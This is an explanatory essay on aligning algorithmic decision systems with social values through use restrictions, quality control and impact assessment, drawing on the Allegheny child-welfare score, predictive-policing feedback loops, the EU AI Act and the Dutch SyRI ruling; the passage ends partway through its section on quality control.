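# Aligning algorithms with social values through use restrictions, quality control and impact assessment

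## What it means to align a whole system, and not only an algorithm, with social values

Public agencies and companies use algorithms to help make decisions about people, such as who gets a visa or a benefit, whom an employer interviews and where the police patrol. An algorithm here is any procedure by which a computer turns data into a score, a ranking or a recommendation, from a formula with a few dozen weights to a large machine-learning model. Some of these systems have harmed people, and not always because the software was faulty. An algorithm that does exactly what its makers intended can still do harm, because the harm also depends on where an organisation uses it, how well it works there and what the staff do with its output.

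Societies have relied mainly on three tools against such harm. They restrict where organisations may use algorithms, require testing and monitoring (quality control), and require a study of the likely effects on people before use begins (impact assessment). All three are attempts at what researchers call value alignment. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) defines this as the problem of designing systems that achieve their specific objectives while staying in line with society's broader values, such as fairness, privacy and safety. A benefits office that treated all applicants equally but processed none of their claims would not meet this definition, because it would fail to achieve its specific objective.

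Osoba and colleagues observe that most alignment research is about the algorithm alone. They study the sociotechnical system, meaning the algorithm and the people, rules and organisation around it, which jointly produce the outcome. In American criminal justice, for instance, officials use risk scores to help decide on detention before trial, sentencing, treatment in prison and parole, and each decision shapes the cases that reach the next one. The system could be unjust even if a check of every score found no bias. A flawless algorithm does not guarantee a just outcome, because people may disregard its output and its data come from earlier human decisions.

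### Caseworkers who override a risk score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on the child-protection hotline decide after each call whether to send an investigator, often without anyone having met the family. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score to consult. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening decisions* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. The model uses county records about everyone connected with the call (earlier referrals, welfare, jail, behavioural health) to estimate the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, and the software converts this estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The score doesn't take into account the allegation itself, which only the person who took the call has heard. A score of 18 or more triggers an investigation that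 is labelled "mandatory", although a supervisor can cancel it.

Supervisors cancelled nearly one in four. Workers rated risk and safety before seeing the score, and across all calls, decisions followed those ratings much more closely than they followed the score.

According to Osoba and colleagues, the model predicted better than existing practice, but caseworkers overrode it more often than was justified, so the gain in accuracy did not carry over to the whole system. The original study, by Chouldechova and colleagues, was more cautious about the overrides. It described those of the highest-risk cases as difficult to explain and left open the possibility that the supervisors were right. The county had deployed the tool just as Pennsylvania set up a statewide hotline, and the two worked badly together. The model might also have been performing worse in the field than it had in testing.

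A software fault later let researchers check this. For a time, the county's database fed the model zeros for some inputs, so staff saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been. Staff investigated 66% of all the cases flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those that the fault had flagged wrongly. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases shown as 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, against around 30% of the rest. This partial correction probably depended on conditions in the office, where staff could still open the original records and had learned the job before there was a score. It is unknown whether people trained with the score from the start would do as well.

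Recordings of caseworkers' discussions in another county give some idea of their reasoning. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026) found that teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When teams departed from a score, they said it relied heavily on old records and did not account for context.

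Later trials suggest that a score can help even when staff don't always follow it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 participants in which teams could consult a similar tool for some families but not others. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated no more families overall and did not follow the scores mechanically. The paper estimates that the algorithm alone would have done worse than workers and algorithm together, but this estimate comes from simulations because no agency could lawfully let the algorithm decide. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) likewise found fewer later reports of maltreatment when supervisors of investigations saw a score.

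However, the effect is not dependable. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county whose case-management software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The morning teams treated high-risk families no differently than the afternoon teams did. They investigated somewhat fewer low-risk families, but this difference faded after the early months.

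The findings on race seem to conflict because each study makes a different comparison. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that the Allegheny algorithm's decisions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) found that introducing the same tool narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home. Workers with the tool can therefore be fairer than either the tool alone or workers without it, which an audit of only the algorithm would not have shown.

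### Police records that feed their own forecast

The other example concerns input data. Predictive policing programs use records of past crime to suggest where to send patrols. Some of those records exist only because an officer was there to see the crime, and the officer may have been there because of an earlier forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out the effects of this feedback mathematically.

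The model has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to recorded crimes. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Ideally, each neighbourhood's share of patrols would come to equal its share of crime.

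Suppose that neighbourhoods A and B have identical crime rates. In the long run, the split of patrols between them settles at a random value, not necessarily half and half. The odds of each value depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start (formally, the value is drawn from a beta distribution with those two numbers as its parameters). The officer collects no data in the neighbourhood not visited, so no one can tell from the records that the two are alike. If the rates differ slightly, the outcome is worse. With a 10% chance of finding crime on a visit to A and 11% on a visit to B, the share of patrols going to B tends to 100%.

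The problem comes entirely from the loop, since the procedure does not refer to race or income and officers in the model record crime accurately.

Reports from residents dampen the loop, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is near, but they do not remove it. In the example just given, A ought to receive about 48% of patrols. The formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives A 46% if residents' reports and officers' discoveries carry equal weight in the data, and 38% if reports carry only a tenth of the weight. How much the loop matters in a real city therefore depends a great deal on what goes into the records.

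An earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the algorithm of PredPol, a commercial program, to drug crime in Oakland, California. It too repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods while the forecasts drifted away from the true rates. A simulation and a mathematical model show that the mechanism is possible, but they do not measure what any police force did. The remedy that Ensign and colleagues propose still supports looking at whole systems, because it changes the data that enter the program and not the program itself.

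### Three tools and the question behind each

A use restriction forbids an algorithm in a given deployment context, or allows it only under stated conditions. The deployment context consists of the decision, the people affected, the users and the institution. Use restrictions address whether anyone should use an algorithm for a decision at all. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans some uses and sets conditions on others. Chouldechova and colleagues offer a thought experiment that helps identify when this question arises. Suppose an oracle could predict without error which children the authorities will remove from home. Removal would still be only a proxy for maltreatment, perhaps a better one for some groups than for others, and knowing that a removal is coming would not tell anyone how to prevent it. Better engineering cannot resolve these concerns. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021),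 in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, advise raising such concerns early, including whether to develop a technology at all, while there is still a choice.

Quality control covers testing before use, monitoring during use, and the organisational procedures that keep both going. It has to establish that a system works in the setting where it is used. The Allegheny model was trained on calls made between 2010 and mid-2014. At the end of 2014, Pennsylvania expanded the list of people who must report suspected abuse. The number of calls rose, and the model was used on a different mix of cases from the one it had been trained on. After the tool was in use, its developers also found that they had overstated its accuracy. They had put siblings from the same call in both the training data and the test data, and had chosen the model's 71 variables using all the data, including the test cases.

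An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured study, begun before a system is used, of whom the system may affect, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. Canada's federal government asks its departments for one. Allegheny County commissioned something close to it, an ethical review by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, before it began using the tool. They compared the tool with the existing process and warned about stigma. They also warned about confirmation bias, in which an investigator who has seen a high score may look for proof of it. The county therefore withholds the scores from investigators. A step like this, meant to reduce an identified risk, is called a mitigation measure.

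It also matters who carries out these checks. Regulators distinguish the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. In Allegheny, a group of university researchers was roughly the provider, and the county was the deployer. Each knew things the other didn't, since the researchers understood the training data and the county knew how its supervisors worked. A check by the organisation that builds or uses a system is a self-assessment. The 2018 Allegheny study is largely a self-assessment, though a candid one, since its authors published their own mistakes. Rhema Vaithianathan, who helped to develop the tool, also co-wrote the study of morning and afternoon meetings, so even the academic evidence on these scores is not wholly independent of the people who make them.

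### Someone has to choose between values

Each of the three tools obliges an organisation to respect society's values, and those values conflict. Gabriel and Ghazavi use the term social value alignment for systems that embody principles widely endorsed by the people they affect. They note that technical researchers have mostly considered one machine with one operator, where the question of whose values should count hardly comes up. Across a whole society the question can't be avoided, because people hold different and reasonable moral views, and no argument will persuade everyone to accept a single theory. Gabriel and Ghazavi propose an inclusive public discussion to find principles that people can accept from many standpoints. That process is slow, and services such as hotlines have to keep taking calls while it goes on.

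Privacy and fairness conflict in practice. Checking whether an algorithm treats a minority fairly requires data on enough of its members, and Osoba and colleagues point out that these people already face a higher privacy risk. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, add that lawmakers sometimes forbid the collection of sensitive attributes such as ethnicity, which the usual technical corrections for bias require.

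The Allegheny developers did have data on race. When they tested a copy of their first model, they found that among investigated children with the top score of 20, the authorities had removed 50% of the Black children and 30% of the white children from their homes. The same score therefore corresponded to different levels of risk, which the developers could not have discovered without data on race.

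Even with the data, designers must still choose a definition of fairness. It might mean that a given score implies the same risk in every group, or that false alarms are equally common in every group. Dolata and colleagues stress that no system can satisfy all the mathematical definitions at once, and that designers get little guidance on which to prefer. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, propose that the people concerned negotiate such trade-offs. They criticise audits for concentrating on bias, which is easy to count, and for consulting only technical staff. Often nobody states the choice. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, sorted 281 papers from language-technology research by the behaviour each tried to bring about, and the label they used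 most often was "underspecified".

People who accept this still disagree about what to do. Some would ban certain uses, or allow them only on strict conditions, however well the algorithm performs. Advocates of quality control think that much of the harm comes from systems that work badly where organisations deploy them, and that testing and monitoring can catch these failures. Supporters of impact assessment want organisations to find out who might be harmed, and commit to remedies, before they start. Sceptics suspect that these procedures produce paperwork and legitimacy more reliably than they protect people.

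Evidence can at least narrow their disagreement on four questions. Do organisations find the harms that matter when they assess themselves? Does anyone carry out, publish and enforce the assessments and audits that the rules require? Does passing the tests make a disputed use acceptable? Do restrictions hold once lawmakers set them?

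## The case for restricting where algorithms may be used

Supporters of use restrictions argue that some uses of algorithms are wrong even when the software works perfectly, such as an app that turns an ordinary photograph of a woman into a nude one. They also argue that some uses cannot work, because the task itself prevents the system from doing what its makers promise. If a use has either problem, testing and repair cannot fix it, so an organisation should decide whether to deploy a system before it starts to work on how.

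Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that a whole class of uses is unworkable. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition covers the Allegheny score and COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts across the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again or miss a court date. It excludes PredPol's crime forecasts, which are about places. It also excludes a program that has learned to mark essays from human examiners, because the program imitates past judgments and doesn't predict anyone's future.

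### Seven shortcomings of predicting what people will do

Wang and colleagues begin with an invented American state that abolishes its minimum driving age. Applicants of any age may drive if they pass a driving test and a statistical model rates their accident risk as low. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers and 10% more teenage drivers. But accidents are rare, so the developers train the model on speeding violations, and they have no data on drivers under 16. Wealth and neighbourhood turn out to predict risk, and some families move house to improve a child's score. Teenagers who fail cannot find out why. Most readers would reject this scheme, and Wang and colleagues think real applications share its defects but have become familiar.

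The most basic of the seven shortcomings they list is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model may correctly predict that a student will leave college, but if the student is about to move to another city, extra tutoring will not help. Decisions can also change the outcome. A judge who sets higher bail because of a predicted risk of reoffending can make reoffending more likely.

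Developers also have to predict something they can measure, which is rarely what they care about. The health company Optum designed ImpactPro to find patients with the greatest medical needs, but had it predict healthcare costs. Costs are a poor guide to need when some people have less access to care. In criminal justice, developers use arrests as a substitute for crimes, although arrests also depend on where the police patrol.

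Training data also rarely match the place where an algorithm is used. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. But in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data. Thresholds based on the larger sample make too many people there look dangerous, and courts detain more of them than they should.

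Even with suitable data, people's lives are hard to predict. Wang and colleagues cite Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple formula with two inputs did almost as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. In medicine, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but outside researchers later measured 0.63. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

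The fifth shortcoming is unequal errors, which better software cannot remove, as a small calculation shows. Imagine two groups of 1,000 defendants, in which 500 people in group A and 200 in group B would reoffend. A tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend, so a flag indicates the same likelihood of reoffending in both. In group A, it flags 500 people, including 200 who would not reoffend, or 40% of all those who would not. In group B, it flags 200 people, including 80 who would not reoffend, or 10% of all those who would not. People who would not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. To equalise these false alarm rates, the designer would have to let a flag indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group or catch a smaller share of the reoffenders in one of them.

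The last two shortcomings concern how people respond to the system. People whom a system judges wrongly need an explanation and a way to appeal, but both take staff time, and saving staff time was a main reason for buying the system. In the Netherlands, authorities using a predictive algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud. Many of the decisions rested on incorrect data, and the parents had no effective way to challenge them. The affair led the cabinet to resign. People also adapt to what a system measures. American transplant officials once considered giving kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life. They rejected the proposal partly because it would have favored patients whose kidneys failed at a young age and so weakened the incentive for people to look after their kidneys.

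Wang and colleagues expect these problems to recur because each comes from a step that every such system requires, such as choosing an outcome to predict or collecting past data. The available remedies remove what makes the method attractive. For instance, an agency could run experiments to learn which interventions work, but it might wait years for results and would no longer have a cheap product that works from existing records.

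To check whether the seven shortcomings recur in practice, *Against Predictive Optimization* examines eight applications, chosen from 47 possible examples of predictive optimization found in a search of 387 reports, articles and web pages. The eight cover pre-trial risk, child maltreatment, hiring, school dropout, credit, suicide, medical risk and life insurance. The paper finds some evidence of every shortcoming in every application, but it rates the evidence as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations, including all seven for the life-insurance tool. It attributes the gaps largely to developers' secrecy. Because the eight were chosen for being consequential and well documented, they cannot show how common the problems are elsewhere. The paper's case therefore rests more on its argument from the steps of modelling than on these examples.

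They conclude that predictive optimization should be presumed illegitimate, but not banned outright. A developer or agency that wants to use it must explain how it avoids each shortcoming, and they supply 27 questions to answer. They demand more justification when the stakes are higher and when people can't go elsewhere. A court that detains people therefore needs far more than a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday. Evidence like the randomised trial that Grimon and Mills ran in child protection could meet this burden, because the trial measured injuries to children and not just whether forecasts came true.

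### Asking whether to build at all

Computing researchers had raised the possibility of not building a technology long before this. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, Eric Baumer and Six Silberman (2011) suggested three questions for designers. Would a low-technology approach work equally well? Would the technology cause more trouble than the situation it is meant to improve? Does it solve the real problem, or only a version that a computer can handle? Solon Barocas, later a co-author of *Against Predictive Optimization*, helped organise a 2020 conference session called *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*.

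Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, turn this concern into a procedure. They borrow the idea of validity from the social sciences, where researchers ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They use this idea to derive questions for a team to discuss and record before it decides whether to build a predictive tool.

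Officials often skip this step. *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo for American state governments, says that too many leaders accept claims of public benefit at face value and go straight to implementation. A survey it cites found that by 2024, 59% of state and local government employees worked for an agency that had made an AI application available. An agency that has already bought a system has a reason to find it acceptable, so it matters that officials ask whether the use is acceptable before they buy.

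### Bans and conditions in the EU AI Act

Restrictions take five main forms: an outright ban, a ban with exceptions, permission on conditions, a temporary halt, and a court ruling against a use already under way. The European Union's AI Act combines bans with conditional permission, and sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the law prohibits uses and practices, not technologies.

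Article 5 of the Act lists the prohibited practices and has applied since 2 February 2025. One of them is building facial-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras. This is an outright ban, with no exception for a worthy purpose or an accurate system. Article 5 also prohibits

- manipulating people, or exploiting weaknesses such as age or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm;
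- scoring people on their social behaviour or personality, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data such as facial images to deduce someone's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation.

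The ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places has the most elaborate exceptions. The legal term, "real-time remote biometric identification", also covers other bodily features. Police may use it only to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even then, the member state must have passed a law allowing it, and the police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.

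High-risk systems are the category below prohibited practices, and organisations may use them if the systems meet set requirements. Some are safety components of products such as medical devices. The rest fall within eight areas listed in *Annex III* of the European Union's AI Act: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Essential services include public benefits, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The requirements include risk management, checks on data, human oversight and adequate accuracy. Lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 for these eight areas. Separate rules cover general-purpose models and the labelling of AI-generated content.

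A small difference can determine whether a system is prohibited or high-risk. Police may not use a system that predicts whether a person will offend solely from profiling. If the prediction does not rest solely on profiling, the system is high-risk instead. Emotion recognition is prohibited in an office and high-risk in most other settings. European lawmakers have therefore accepted part of the argument for restriction, but they treat hiring, credit and life insurance, three of the applications that Wang and colleagues studied, as acceptable with good safeguards.

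A system in one of the eight areas can still escape the high-risk class through what lawyers call the filter, in Article 6(3). The wording on the European Commission's *Article 6* page exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". At least one of four conditions must hold. The system is intended

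- to perform a narrow procedural task;
- to improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- to perform a task that prepares for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, behaviour or performance at work. Software that scores job applicants could not pass the filter, though software that only copies their applications into a standard form plausibly could.

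The provider decides whether its own system passes, which the law firm Freshfields describes as a self-declaration. The provider must write down its reasoning before it sells the system or puts it into service, show this to the authorities on request and enter the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing the database entry, but according to another law firm, Lewis Silkin, the proposal did not survive the legislative process.

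### The 2026 bans on sexual images

In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026. The first bans AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The second bans AI systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, subject to a defence in national law for people with a legal right to handle it.

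These bans are the clearest support for the claim that some uses are wrong however well the system works, because a more realistic image does more harm to the person it shows. In its reasons for the law, the European Union describes non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and abuse, particularly against women, and mentions the spread of "nudification" apps.

Most image generators have many lawful purposes, however, so the law had to specify who breaks it. A provider breaks it by offering a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. A provider also breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. These include removing harmful images from the training data, training the model to refuse requests, and filtering its output.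 A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to make the material. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons or clothing try-on programs that expose no intimate parts.

The rule effectively bans nudification apps, but the provider of a general-purpose image model may keep selling it if its safeguards are good enough. Someone has to test those safeguards, so even this prohibition depends partly on quality control.

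### A halt in New York and a ban in Illinois

A temporary halt suits cases where lawmakers suspect harm but want evidence before they decide. In December 2020, New York State suspended the purchase and use of biometric identification in public and private schools until state officials had studied it. In September 2023, after the study, the education commissioner, Betty Rosa, prohibited schools from buying or using facial recognition. She allowed local decisions on other biometrics, such as fingerprint readers, provided schools considered privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. The halt allowed public debate to take place before schools installed cameras, rather than afterwards as usual.

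Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025 through its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Nobody may offer therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, detect emotions or mental states, or produce treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved. They may use it for administrative work such as scheduling and, with the patient's written consent, to help with records of recorded sessions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

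The Illinois law does not allow a chatbot to practise therapy alone, even if it performs well in trials. It reserves that role for people who hold a licence and can lose it. A supporter of restriction would argue that someone must be responsible for the treatment, and that a chatbot's accuracy does not settle who. A critic would reply that some people cannot get a therapist at all.

### The Dutch ruling on SyRI

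Courts can restrict the use of an algorithm after it has begun. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) was a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It let municipalities, the tax administration and other agencies combine their records on the residents of an area. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the judges later found it hard to imagine any personal information that would not qualify. A risk model gave points for each indicator of possible fraud and marked people whose total passed a threshold. Officials reviewed these cases and filed a "risk report" on those they thought worth investigating. A report could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person concerned.

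Civil-rights groups led by the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. The Hague District Court (2020) decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The article allows governments to interfere with private life only if the law provides for the interference and it is "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim such as the country's economic wellbeing.

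The judges accepted much of the state's argument. They agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing social need, citing undisputed estimates of 153 million euros in social security fraud and between half a billion and a billion euros in welfare fraud. They also agreed that the government should use new technology against fraud, and did not require it to prove in advance that SyRI worked. The OpenGlobalRights commentary *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* welcomed the outcome but found the acceptance of a pressing need somewhat disappointing.

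SyRI failed on the remaining requirement, a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion into private life. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree and not a self-learning system, but gave the judges no way to check this. People could hardly defend themselves against a risk report without knowing how the model worked or even that the report existed. The government confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The Hague District Court saw a risk that the system would link fraud to low income or an immigrant background, and the judges could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with this risk without access to the model. No independent body reviewed beforehand whether each project needed all the data it combined.

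The court ruled that the provisions governing SyRI have no binding effect. Its judgment establishes that a government cannot defend an intrusive system with assurances that nobody can verify. *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the court's summary published the same day, says the legislation fell short "in its current form". The judgment therefore does not establish that scoring citizens for fraud is wrong in itself, and a more open system with independent review might have survived.

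The government kept the indicators secret so that people could not change their behaviour to avoid them. Wang and colleagues' list of shortcomings includes both gaming and the lack of effective appeals, and SyRI shows that fixing one can worsen the other, because publishing the indicators helps people challenge a score but also helps cheats avoid detection. The case also shows that relying on courts can be slow. The Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had warned about the breadth of the data in 2014, six years before the ruling.

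### The human decision left in its place

The main objection to restriction is that someone must still decide who gets a loan or which family to investigate, and people may do this worse than an algorithm. Human judgment varies from one official to the next, and it can be biased without leaving any record. In *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, Stefanía Ægisdóttir, Michael White and colleagues (2006) pooled 56 years of studies comparing mental-health practitioners with statistical methods. The statistical methods were somewhat more accurate, by 13% in the most rigorous studies. Child protection offers more direct evidence. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps in Allegheny County narrowed after the county introduced the score, so a ban there might have left those gaps wider.

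Human involvement does not prevent unfairness either. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona's public employment service, where staff choose search terms, run them through a commercial platform and pick a shortlist by hand. Staff had no formal criteria and did not record their reasons. For jobs with mid-range salaries, women were shortlisted at 79% of the rate for men, although the overall rates were almost equal. The platform's vendor did not reveal how its matching worked, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the software and how much from the staff, or whether removing the software would have closed it.

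Wang and colleagues reply that an unaided official is only one of the alternatives. For many tasks, a short formula that staff can work out by hand is about as accurate as machine learning and much easier to explain and contest. Legislators can set eligibility rules in public. Where places are scarce and success is hard to predict, as in college admissions, an institution can hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Sometimes it can remove the need for a prediction, for instance by helping defendants get to court instead of jailing those who seem likely to miss the date. Each option has drawbacks. Eligibility rules are crude and open to lobbying, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a lottery would be suitable for setting bail.

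Part of the disagreement is about how many decisions need only a prediction. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues discuss, compare such decisions to choosing whether to take an umbrella. Carrying one does not affect the weather, so a person needs only a good forecast. They believe many policy problems are like this. Wang and colleagues say they have not found a policy problem that needs only a prediction, because officials nearly always need to know what their intervention will do. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right, an accuracy test does much to justify a system. If not, an agency has to measure what happens to people with and without the system.

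Some of the seven shortcomings apply equally to the alternatives. The arithmetic of false alarms applies to a judge or a points formula as much as to COMPAS, and officials who decide by intuition also work from poor information. These points refute a vendor's promise of fairness or accuracy, but they are no reason to prefer an official's judgment to an algorithm. Wang and colleagues similarly concede that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm.

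The objection is therefore strongest against a blanket ban on prediction in services that must make decisions anyway, such as child protection. It is weaker against a presumption against use, because an agency can overcome the presumption by showing that people fare better with the system than with the best alternative. It is also weak against several of the EU's outright bans, because no official has to do the same job by hand when a nudification app or an indiscriminately collected database of faces disappears.

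## The case for quality control

Many of the algorithms that have harmed people did not work. Michigan used a program called MIDAS to detect fraud in unemployment benefits, and it wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases. One person accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. The main attraction of quality control is that people who disagree about policy can still support it. Whether they want a harsh or a lenient policy on fraud, they can agree that the state should not accuse honest claimants, and can therefore demand tests of the program.

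In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe the Michigan case and make a more general argument. People may disagree about whether a working product's benefits outweigh its costs, but a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh and should not be on the market. Whether a product works is also often easier to measure than whether it is just, and harder for a vendor to dispute. Yet critics of AI tend to assume, as salespeople do, that the technology works. Auditors of hiring tools, for example, mostly check the four-fifths rule, under which a tool should select people from each protected group at no less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. They rarely check whether the tool picks people who are good at the job, so a tool that chose applicants at random would normally pass.

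Raji and colleagues searched a database of more than 800 incidents to find out how systems fail, and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology led to the reported harm. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as recognising criminals by their faces. Others had design faults, broke down when conditions changed after deployment, or could never do what the vendor had advertised. The collection cannot show what share of all systems fail, because every case is a failure. The cases are also old for AI, which has become far more capable since 2021, but a more capable model will still mislead a benefits office if it learns from the wrong records or if the office's claimants differ from the people in those records.

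### Predicting the right thing about the right people

A program can pass a test and still be useless if the test measures the wrong thing. Coston and Kawakami therefore treat validity, or whether a model measures what it is supposed to measure, as a precondition for fairness. Suppose a court wants to know which defendants will commit crimes, but the model predicts arrests. Even if an engineer makes its errors in predicting arrests equally common among Black and white defendants, the court still won't know whether the model treats the two groups fairly.

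The mismatch may lie in the outcome that the model predicts, in its inputs or in the people it learns from. The outcome is hard to get right because hotline staff need to know what would happen to a family if nobody stepped in, while an agency's records show what happened after it acted. Suppose an investigator finds a family in trouble and arranges help, and the child comes to no harm. A model trained on that record learns that such families are low-risk, and staff who rely on it will leave the next one alone. Statisticians can correct for the effect of earlier interventions, but only if they have data on everything that influenced both the agency's decisions and the outcomes.

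An algorithm's inputs need a plausible connection to the outcome it predicts. A photograph of a face has no such connection to criminality. The connection can be indirect. Race helped predict deaths from Covid-19, for instance, and one plausible reason is that it affects access to healthcare.

The data often cover only people whom earlier decisions selected. A lender, for example, learns who defaults only among the applicants it approved. Coston and Kawakami report that a lending model's performance differed less between groups among approved applicants than among all applicants. They also cite work on police stops in New York, in which error rates were equal among the people stopped but unequal among the city's residents as a whole. An audit that uses only the agency's own files can miss this kind of unfairness.

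Coston and Kawakami suggest a way to find problems with the outcome a tool predicts. A team writes down what it would ask an oracle who knew the future and compares that question with its data. Hotline staff might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The county's records show only whether someone reported the family again and whether the authorities removed the child, and people are more likely to report poor families regardless of the actual risk. The team can then check its substitute against an independent measure. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues did this for the Allegheny tool and found that children with high scores were at greater risk of a later hospital visit for an injury, which makes removal from home a more credible substitute for harm.

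### The same fraud flag in two offices

Even a valid model can be useful in one place and harmful in another. For example, suppose two benefits offices each use a program that catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. Each office runs it on 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent in office A and 20% in office B.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 2,000 |
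| Fraudulent claims flagged | 160 | 1,600 |
| Honest claims | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 980 | 800 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 67% |
| Share of all claims classified correctly | 90% | 88% |

The same software produces flags that are probably wrong in office A and probably right in office B, because office A has so many honest claimants that 10% of them far outnumber the fraudsters. In general, the share of flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *s* the share of fraud that the program catches and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags. For flags in office A to be as reliable as those in office B, the program would have to flag only about 0.8% of honest claims instead of 10%.

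The figures in a sales brochure may not show the problem. Overall accuracy is slightly higher in office A, where six in seven people flagged are honest, and a program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate there. The AUC doesn't help either, because it doesn't depend on the share of claims that are fraudulent.

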